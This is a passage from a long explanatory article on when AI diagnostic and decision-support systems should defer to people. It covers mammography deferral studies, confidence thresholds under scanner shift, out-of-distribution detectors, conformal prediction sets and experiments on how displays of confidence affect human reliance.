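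Wrong marks on healthy scans did not cause similar harm. Specificity, the share of healthy scans that readers correctly cleared, was 39% with these marks and 21% without them. The product gave each mark a suspicion score from 10 to 100, and a low score may have reassured the readers. False alarms can still mislead inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that such readers called 19 of 30 brain scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions.

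### Deferral, coverage and error

Deferral avoids some of this by not showing the radiologist the model's less certain scores. The model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it is. The programme sets two thresholds, say 0.05 and 0.95. The model clears scans that score below 0.05 and flags those above 0.95. A radiologist reads everything in between without seeing the score.

Two numbers describe the result:

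$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases the model decides}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{error among decided cases} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions by the model}}{\text{cases the model decides}}$$

If the model decides 600 of 1,000 scans and gets six wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error among decided cases is 1%. Moving the thresholds further apart lowers coverage and should also lower the error, provided that extreme scores are more reliable than middling ones. Neither number means much without the other, because a developer can make the error look tiny by letting the model decide only the easiest tenth of the scans.

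In screening, coverage and error rate can be misleading even when reported together. A program that called every scan normal would have full coverage and an error rate below 1%, but it would miss every cancer. Researchers therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferral on past scans from the German screening programme. They chose the lower threshold so that most cancers in a separate set of scans scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy scans scored below it. The table gives results for 82,851 scans from two screening sites that supplied no training data. The sensitivity and specificity for deferral are those of the model and one radiologist together.

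| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy scans the model cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, 95% of cancers above the lower threshold | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, 97% above | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, 98% above | 90.7% | 93.7% | 53.1% |
| Deferral, 99% above | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

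The model was less accurate than a radiologist when it decided every scan. When it left the scans it was unsure about to the radiologist, the two together did better than the radiologist alone, because the model only has to be better on the scans it decides. As the lower threshold became stricter, the two found more cancers, but the radiologist had to read more scans and recalled more healthy women.

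The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision. It also included only cancers that the screening programme had found at the time, so it could not count any errors on cancers that both of the original radiologists had missed. Vara, the company that sells the software, funded the study and employed several of its researchers.

### A "normal" tag in German clinics

Twelve German screening sites then used Vara's product between 2021 and 2023, in a study called PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using the software with 201,079 whose radiologists did not use it. The software tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal. It classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but did not show this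 until the radiologist had given an opinion. If the radiologist had cleared such a scan, an alert then showed where to look again. Radiologists still read every scan, so no decision was left to the model alone.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with it and 38.3 without. The software showed 2,233 late alerts. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The timing probably helped, because a radiologist who must commit to an opinion first cannot simply adopt the software's.

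The "normal" tag came first and may have had the opposite effect. In the software group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans with this tag, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, whose scans the software had also classified, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 "normal" scans, or 23 per 100,000. Some of the difference could be cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on those the software gave no opinion on. But 45 cancers are too few to settle this, and the study did not assign scans to the two groups at random.

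The lack of random assignment weakens the main result too. Radiologists could see the tag in their list before they opened a scan, and some read the "normal" scans with Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read each scan, and tested the adjustment in several ways. The adjustment matters a great deal because the unadjusted recall rate was higher with the software (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4).

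More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. The software group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the comparison group, with 15.0% fewer recalls. This calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which are usually found months or years later.

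### Scans that no radiologist reads

Dutch researchers simulated a system in which the model could also recall women without a radiologist. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their test on 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. They set the thresholds on half of the data and tested the system on the other half. The model gave each scan a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The best measure they tried was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when that probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%.

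The model was certain about 38% of the scans and decided those alone, while two radiologists read each of the others. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 if two radiologists had read every scan, and would have recalled almost exactly as many women. The model was more accurate on the scans it was certain about. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a scan with cancer higher than a healthy one, was 0.96 for those scans and 0.87 for the rest.

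The model, when confident, would have missed only one of the cancers that screening had found. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman, and the first of her two radiologists had also missed it. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so they would benefit less from any time saved. The model alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions. Sarah Verboom, who presented the work, noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could review the model's recalls as well as its uncertain cases.

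A Spanish trial tested automatic clearance on new patients. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the scans of 31,301 women went through two procedures in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, the software cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The second procedure reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it also recalled 14.8% more women, which exceeded the trial's limit. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

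Scans that the software cleared could not lead to recalls, so the increase in recalls must have come from scans that radiologists read with its support. The trial deferred difficult scans to radiologists but also showed them the software's assessment, which deferral is meant to avoid. Withholding that assessment might have reduced recalls, but it might also have meant finding fewer cancers.

The number of missed cancers depends on how low the clearance threshold is. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which a triage system could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

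The best evidence on missed cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden. It counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, which was enough to conclude that AI was no worse. According to ecancer, the model sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so it never cleared anyone by itself. The trial therefore supports using AI to replace the second radiologist on low-risk scans, but is weaker evidence for replacing both.

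Another possibility is to have a radiologist read every scan but show the AI's opinion only when it seems reliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented in December 2026, that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, for which radiologists should rely on their own judgment. Readers found 61.7% of cancers unaided, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 93% or 95% with the new system (the article gives both figures). Of the scans that unaided readers cleared, only 66.4% were free of cancer. In ordinary screening that figure is above 99%, so the test must have contained an unusually large share of cancers. Readers may behave differently when at most one scan in a hundred shows cancer.

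### Confident decisions about unfamiliar scans

Leibig and colleagues, PRAIM and the Dutch team all based the model's confidence on its own estimate of how suspicious a scan looked. On an unfamiliar scan, that estimate can be both extreme and wrong, as the first section explains. Deferral then fails because some of the scans that most need a radiologist never reach one.

A change of equipment or time period can make a model's thresholds unsuitable. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system at two British screening services. They set its threshold with data from 2016 and ran the system in the background in 2023, without affecting anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and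 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team adjusted the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In the older data, it had recalled 10.9% of women scanned with a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner and 6.3% of those scanned with the older model.

The system still ranked scans about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods. But its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, and a deferral system depends on its thresholds. The error was easy to notice here because recalls more than doubled. If the scores had shifted downwards, a deferral system would have cleared more women with cancer, and the first sign might have been a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A sudden drop in detected cancers would be hard to recognise, since there were only 73 among the 9,266 women in the 2023 test.

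An invented example shows how a few unfamiliar scans can add many errors. Of 1,000 scans, 950 are ordinary and 50 are unfamiliar, perhaps because they come from a new scanner. The model is confident enough to decide 760 of the ordinary scans, with an error rate of 1%, and 30 of the unfamiliar ones, with an error rate of 30%. The clinic then adds a detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar scans and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Radiologists read every scan it flags.

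| Scans | Decided without the detector | Errors | Decided with the detector | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (950) | 760 | 7.6 | 722 | 7.2 |
| Unfamiliar (50) | 30 | 9.0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| All (1,000) | 790 | 16.6 | 728 | 9.0 |

Without the detector, unfamiliar scans make up under 4% of the decided cases but cause more than half of the errors. The detector reduces errors from 16.6 to 9.0 and coverage from 79.0% to 72.8%. Radiologists then read 62 more scans. If they read all of them correctly, they prevent 7.6 of the model's errors, or about one for every eight additional scans.

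The calculation assumes that the detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar scans that the model is confident about. A detector might well do worse on these scans, especially if it uses the same information as the model's confidence. If it caught only 40%, 18 would remain, with 5.4 errors, and the total would be 12.6.

### How to detect an unfamiliar scan

The simplest detector flags an input when the highest softmax score, the percentage the model gives its leading answer, is low. It uses scores the model has already calculated, so it needs no extra computation. With only two possible answers, though, it adds almost nothing to deferral, because both checks depend on the same score. A mammogram that scores 97% for "normal" passes both, whether or not it resembles the training data.

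A distance detector ignores the answer and asks how unusual the scan is. Before a network gives its answer, it converts the scan into a list of numbers called features. The developers record the average of each feature over the training scans and how much it varies. If one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a scan with a value of 18 is four standard deviations away. For many features at once, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

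$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)$$

where *x* is the new scan's list of features, *μ* the list of averages, and *Σ* a table of how the features vary separately and together. A scan can have ordinary values for every single feature and still be far away, if the combination is rare. The weakness is that the network learned its features in order to find cancer. If they do not reflect what is strange about a scan, the distance will be small.

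The energy score uses the raw scores that softmax turns into percentages:

$$E = -\ln\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

In the first section's tree app, raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 gave exactly the same percentages as −92, −98 and −99, because softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Energy keeps that level, and is about −8 for the first picture and +92 for the second. High energy means that no answer fits well, so the detector would flag the second picture. But the theorem on ReLU networks shows that the top raw score can also grow without limit far from the training data. The energy then becomes very low, and the strange input looks especially familiar.

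Developers can also train several networks on the same data, each starting from different random values, and flag scans on which they disagree. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar scans but does little to determine their answers on unfamiliar ones. If five networks put the chance of cancer at 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 3%, the scan is probably familiar. Answers of 1%, 90%, 5%, 70% and 2% suggest that it is unfamiliar. Using several networks takes more computing than using one, and networks with the same gaps in their training data can agree on a wrong answer.

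To test a detector, researchers mix familiar inputs held out of training with inputs from another source. They may then report the AUC, here the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a higher "strangeness" score than a familiar one, or the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The result depends largely on which unfamiliar inputs they choose. Nearly any detector can separate mammograms from photographs of cats, but a screening clinic is far more likely to need to separate one scanner's mammograms from another's, which is much harder.

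The breast studies suggest that catching unfamiliar scans is also the wrong goal in some cases. The two sites in Leibig and colleagues' main test were new to the model, but it performed about as well there (AUC 0.951) as at the sites that had supplied its training data (0.944). A detector that flagged every scan from the new sites would have scored perfectly in a standard test, yet it would have sent all of them to radiologists for no benefit. In the British test, the model's scores shifted for whole groups of women but still ranked scans well, so moving the threshold was a better remedy than deferring everyone. A detector is most useful for catching an occasional odd scan among familiar ones. The most informative test would count how many of the model's confident errors the detector removes for each extra scan a radiologist has to read.

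### Learning when to defer

Using a fixed threshold to pass uncertain cases to a radiologist works best if the radiologist does better whenever the model is unsure, which may not be true because a scan can be hard for both. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and its sister company DeepMind that learns from past cases which of the two is more likely to be right. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It doesn't use the image or change the model, so a hospital could add it to any company's software that provides scores.

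Here are invented results for three ranges of scores, from a model that predicts cancer when the score is above 0.5.

| Score | Scans | Cancers | Model misses | Model's false alarms | Radiologist misses | Radiologist's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.05 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.20–0.30 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Suppose that a programme would accept up to 50 false alarms to find one more cancer. It should then defer a range of scores when

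$$50 \times \text{extra cancers found} > \text{extra false alarms}$$

In the lowest range, a radiologist would find one more cancer than the model but raise 300 more false alarms, so the model should decide. In the middle range, the radiologist would find seven more cancers and raise 60 more false alarms, which justifies deferring to the radiologist. In the top range, the radiologist would raise 40 fewer false alarms but miss four more cancers, so the model should decide.

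Real data are too sparse for narrow ranges like these. Dvijotham and colleagues trained the rule on a British set of 12,169 cases with only 243 cancers, so a single unusual case could move a threshold a long way. CoDoC therefore fits smooth curves to the scores before comparing the model with the clinicians.

On a separate set of 25,856 British women, CoDoC passed difficult cases to the usual pair of radiologists, with a third opinion where necessary. Specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% when the radiologists read every case, and sensitivity was no worse. CoDoC also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In an American test, it kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, though the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

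Results were mixed for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, using five commercial systems that detect signs of the disease. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence scores could have significantly improved the results. A hospital has to check whether deferral works with its own software and staff before relying on it.

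The researchers report that CoDoC's advantage held across different diseases, countries, clinicians and AI systems. In the American test, however, they had trained the rule on 7,074 examinations from the same source as the test cases. CoDoC cannot detect an unfamiliar scan, because it receives only the score. If a scan from a new machine scores 0.02, CoDoC treats it like every earlier scan that scored 0.02, nearly all of which were healthy. A detector that examines the scan itself would have to flag it before CoDoC acts on the score.

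Retraining the rule after a change of scanner takes time, because someone has to establish which women had cancer. In the British data, this relied on 39 months of follow-up. Until enough new outcomes are known, a clinic can watch for sudden changes in the share of scans the model clears or flags, and have radiologists read a random sample of the scans it clears.

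## Experiments on showing people confidence, uncertainty or no answer at all

Developers can show every answer instead of deferring uncertain cases, and add something to help people judge it, such as a confidence percentage, an explanation or a list of alternatives. Researchers have tested how people respond to each of these, and to software that withholds its answer. Only three of the experiments below used poor or unusual pictures: distant animals, objects at odd angles, and photographs with added noise. The others used ordinary inputs, some of which the AI got wrong.

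### Relying less and telling right from wrong

People may accept fewer wrong answers simply because they accept fewer answers of any kind, rather than because they are better at recognising the wrong ones. Suppose software answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who overrides one of the 20 wrong answers ends up with the right one. The table shows invented results for three displays.

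| Display | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | Users' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% |
| Answer with a general warning | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62% |
| Answer with a useful cue | 4 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86% |

With the warning, users catch three times as many errors, but only because they override 30% of all answers, and their accuracy falls. With the cue, they override right answers less often and wrong ones more often.

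A general warning can still help when inputs are poor. If the pictures were so blurred that the software got only 30 of the 100 right, the same warning would raise users' accuracy from 34% to 42%.

### Percentages adjusted for perception

A calibrated percentage helps only if people act on it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people a predicted chance of rain for each of 20 days and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people, playing loan officers, judged each application and could revise their decision after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibrating the scores made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed them.

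The uncalibrated scores were only mildly wrong, though. Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, so the percentages moved by less than ten points on average. Few people would change their plans because the chance of rain was 72% instead of 80%. Calibration might matter more for badly degraded inputs, where the error can reach 0.3.

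Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

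where *p* is the stated probability and *γ* controls the size of the distortion. At 0.71, the value in this study, people treat 90% like 79% and 10% like 17%. The adjustment reverses the formula, so the screen shows about 90% when the chance is 79%, and about 10% when it is 17%.

People's decisions followed the scores most closely when these were both calibrated and adjusted, although in the loan task the difference from scores that were only adjusted was not statistically significant. People did not report trusting the calibrated and adjusted scores more.

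Following a score closely is useful only if the score is right. Participants in the rain task saw only the score, so they could not recognise a wrong one. The adjustment also makes the displayed number untrue, so a doctor who takes percentages literally would think a patient with a 17% risk of disease had a 10% risk. People would presumably also follow an overconfident score more closely on a blurred picture.

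In an earlier study cited by Nizri and colleagues, Zhang and others found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but did not by themselves improve decisions. Improvement also depended on whether people had enough knowledge that the model lacked.

### The wording of a chatbot's answer

Chatbot users usually have to judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right and compared their estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants could not see. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

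On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and were poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities but only 0.59 to 0.60 for people. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had chosen questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better, which could explain some of their overconfidence but not their difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones.

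Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. This brought people's confidence closer to the true accuracy and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the probability works better than a general warning because the wording varies from answer to answer. It still depends on internal probabilities that track accuracy, and the researchers did not test these on degraded inputs.

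In the multiple-choice tasks, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When the answers differed, people were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

### Explanations and agreement

A more detailed display might help people find the weak point in a piece of advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right about 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the specifications, an explanation, or both.

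| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all judgments, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, overriding it at random would have meant rejecting three correct verdicts for every incorrect one. Participants rejected about two, so they had some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Even so, all four groups would have done better to accept all the advice, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

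The extra detail did not improve that ability. It made people follow the advice more often, which raised their accuracy because most of the advice was right. If most of the advice had been wrong, the same displays would probably have lowered their accuracy.

Showing people two separate verdicts changed their behaviour when the verdicts agreed but not when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, participants followed correct advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Both verdicts also came from the same model, just as the Hebrew and English mistranslations of "good morning" both came from one company's software. Only 16 of the 64 cars came with wrong advice,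 so the results for wrong advice are less certain.

Agreement among models had a similar effect in *More Isn't Always Better*, by Tsuchiya and Baba (2026). The 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time and decided again. Participants were more accurate with a small panel of models than with a single one, but a larger panel was no better. They relied too much on unanimous advice. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. If a hospital shows doctors the answers of several models, the doctors may therefore become too confident when a blurred scan causes all the models to make the same mistake.

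### A set of possible answers

Software can also return a set of answers that probably includes the right one. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets so that they omit the right answer no more often than the developer allows.

Suppose the developer of the tree app wants sets that include the right species 90% of the time. She photographs 19 trees whose species she knows and writes down the percentage the app gives the right species for each photo. She sorts these percentages from highest to lowest, and the 18th is 12%. From then on, the app lists every species that receives at least 12%.

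| The app's percentages for a new photograph | Set shown to the user |
|---|---|
| Ash 97%, oak 2%, beech 1% | Ash |
| Ash 70%, oak 20%, beech 10% | Ash or oak |
| Ash 45%, oak 35%, beech 20% | Ash, oak or beech |

The 90% comes from counting. With a new photograph there are 20 percentages for right answers, including the new one, which nobody knows yet. If the new photograph is of the same kind as the others, its percentage is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set omits the right tree only if that percentage comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general,

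$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where *x* is the input, *y* the right answer, *C*(*x*) the set and *α* the error rate the developer has chosen. This is the coverage guarantee (coverage here means how often the sets include the right answer, not how many cases a system decides). It holds even if the app's percentages are badly calibrated, although a poor model will need larger sets.

The guarantee requires the old and new photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have come in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If the developer took her 19 photographs in daylight, the app might give the right tree less than 12% in four out of ten photographs taken at dusk, and the sets would then include it only 60% of the time. The sets may also not get larger to show that the app is less reliable. If the app gives 97% to the wrong tree, the set contains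 only that tree, so the answer looks certain. No set can be right for a maple, because maple is not one of the answers the app can give.

Like the calibration error, the guarantee is only an average. If blurred photographs are rare, the guarantee can hold even when the sets omit the right tree for every blurred photograph.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, asked each of 450 people to identify either an object in a photograph, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, one group worked alone, another always saw three suggestions, and a third saw conformal sets. Both kinds of suggestion included the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average and grew with the model's uncertainty.

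People given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three suggestions in all three tasks (59.1% against 55.4% in the emotion task). But in two of the tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than the people who had its help. In the emotion task, for example, it was right 67.2% of the time. The sets clearly saved time compared with working alone only in the Wikipedia task.

It is unclear whether the sets helped people reject wrong suggestions. The researchers told participants how often the sets would include the right answer, and participants chose answers outside the sets about as often as the sets were wrong. For objects, the sets included the right answer 94% of the time, and people chose from them 95% of the time. They may have recognised the wrong sets, or they may have ignored about one set in twenty at random. For objects the model often misidentified, such as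 bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people working alone.

The object photographs were deliberately awkward, and each appeared for only 0.22 seconds. But Cresswell and colleagues had calibrated the sets on photographs from the same collection, so the guarantee still applied.

*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier experiments in which people sorted photographs with added noise into 16 categories. Those who saw conformal sets were right about 85% of the time, and those who worked alone about 77%. The two groups came from separate experiments, so the sets may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that sets can help people with noisy pictures, at least if developers calibrate them on similar noise.

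*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set, even a valid one, is not well defined. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" can't tell from the set whether pneumonia is nine times as likely as heart failure or only slightly more likely. Calibrated probabilities would help her weigh the treatments, but with only a set she has to judge the odds herself.

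### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept an answer. One example is asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice. These features reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but the designs that improved people's performance tended to be less popular and less trusted. People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most, so the features may do less for those most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

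Deciding before seeing any advice does not always protect people from overrelying on it. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study made a prediction first, and unanimous panels still swayed them too much. Deciding first also limits how much time software can save, because somebody has to judge every case unaided.

When a picture is badly blurred, "I can't tell" may be the most useful first decision. If police officers had to record that before the software named anyone, they would find it harder to claim later that they had recognised the suspect themselves.

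### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Fingerprint examiners use search software much like face search. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a police procedure in which the examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene before seeing any print from the database. An examiner who sees the clean print first may find its features in a smudged mark that does not contain them. The police force was also considering removing the similarity scores and shuffling the candidate prints, though Gibb and Riemen say this needs more research.

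Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The effect was stronger for difficult prints, so poor marks probably need the most protection from such information.

If the list were shuffled, examiners would still favour the candidate at the top, as they did in the experiment by Dror and others. But that candidate would be there by chance, so two examiners with differently shuffled lists would tend to favour different people, and their disagreement could reveal a weak match. Shuffling would also slow examiners down, because in a list of 50 they would look at about 25 candidates on average before reaching the right one, instead of usually finding him near the top.

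The case for hiding scores is weaker, at least for faces. In Stewart and Kukucka's study, random scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants, but not whom they chose. Hiding scores also removes useful information, such as a narrow gap between the top two candidates' scores. An agency could keep that information by showing examiners the scores after they have recorded a decision.

### Telling people that the model has no answer

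Simulations of deferral, like the one on German mammograms, assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and written cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient can have several at once, and each needs its own treatment. The software predicted each cause separately, so it could withhold one prediction and show the others.

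Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. In the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions. For the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Withholding the wrong prediction restored part of the lost accuracy.

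But when the model deferred, clinicians more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. The increase was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice. All of them had ticked a box to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some may still have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have it. In acute respiratory failure, leaving out a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

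A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses when they chose which predictions to withhold. They could withhold every wrong prediction and only about one right prediction for every eight wrong ones. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), had a more encouraging result. Participants looked for animals in 80 pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, all of which the AI model was uncertain about. Animals in such pictures can be distant, camouflaged or partly out of view. With each picture, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither. Telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate, provided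 they did not also see its prediction.

The message may have prompted people to look harder. The finding about the predictions is less surprising, because the researchers balanced the pictures so that the model was right about only half of them.

The two studies' results may differ because of what else was on the screen. When the wildlife model deferred, people saw only the picture. The clinicians could still see predictions for other conditions, and a high score for pneumonia may have made heart failure seem less likely. If so, withholding the whole assessment, as deferral does with mammograms, should be safer than withholding part of it.

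### Choosing when to show advice

Software could also withhold advice whenever it is unlikely to improve the person's decision, however confident the model is. Giacchetta and colleagues define the value of showing advice on a case *x* as

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

where *r*₀ is the chance that people get the case wrong without the advice and *r*₁ the chance that they get it wrong with it. If people misjudge a certain kind of picture 40% of the time alone and 25% of the time with advice, showing it is worth 15 percentage points. If advice raises their errors from 10% to 18%, the value is −8 points and the software should hide it. The rule has to learn these rates from past decisions made with and without advice.

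In past decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. The researchers calculated that showing advice only on emails the rule selected, at most about 30% of them, would have raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing advice on the emails that looked most uncertain worked less well, because advice does not always help in hard cases.

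Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the rule on 545 people in two studies. Participants judged 20 items and could see advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. Either they chose when to see the advice or the rule determined when it was shown. With noisy photographs, participants were right 80% of the time under the rule and 77% of the time when they chose for themselves. With emails, there was no clear difference (82% under the rule and 83% when participants chose).

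One reason may be that people take less notice of advice they did not ask for. On the same emails, they followed 96% of the advice they had requested but only 85% of the advice that appeared automatically. Following all the automatic advice would have raised their accuracy from 82% to 85%. The photographs also had the same kind of noise as those the rule had learned from. With a new kind of damage, the rule could show advice where people would do better without it.

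### Learning from feedback

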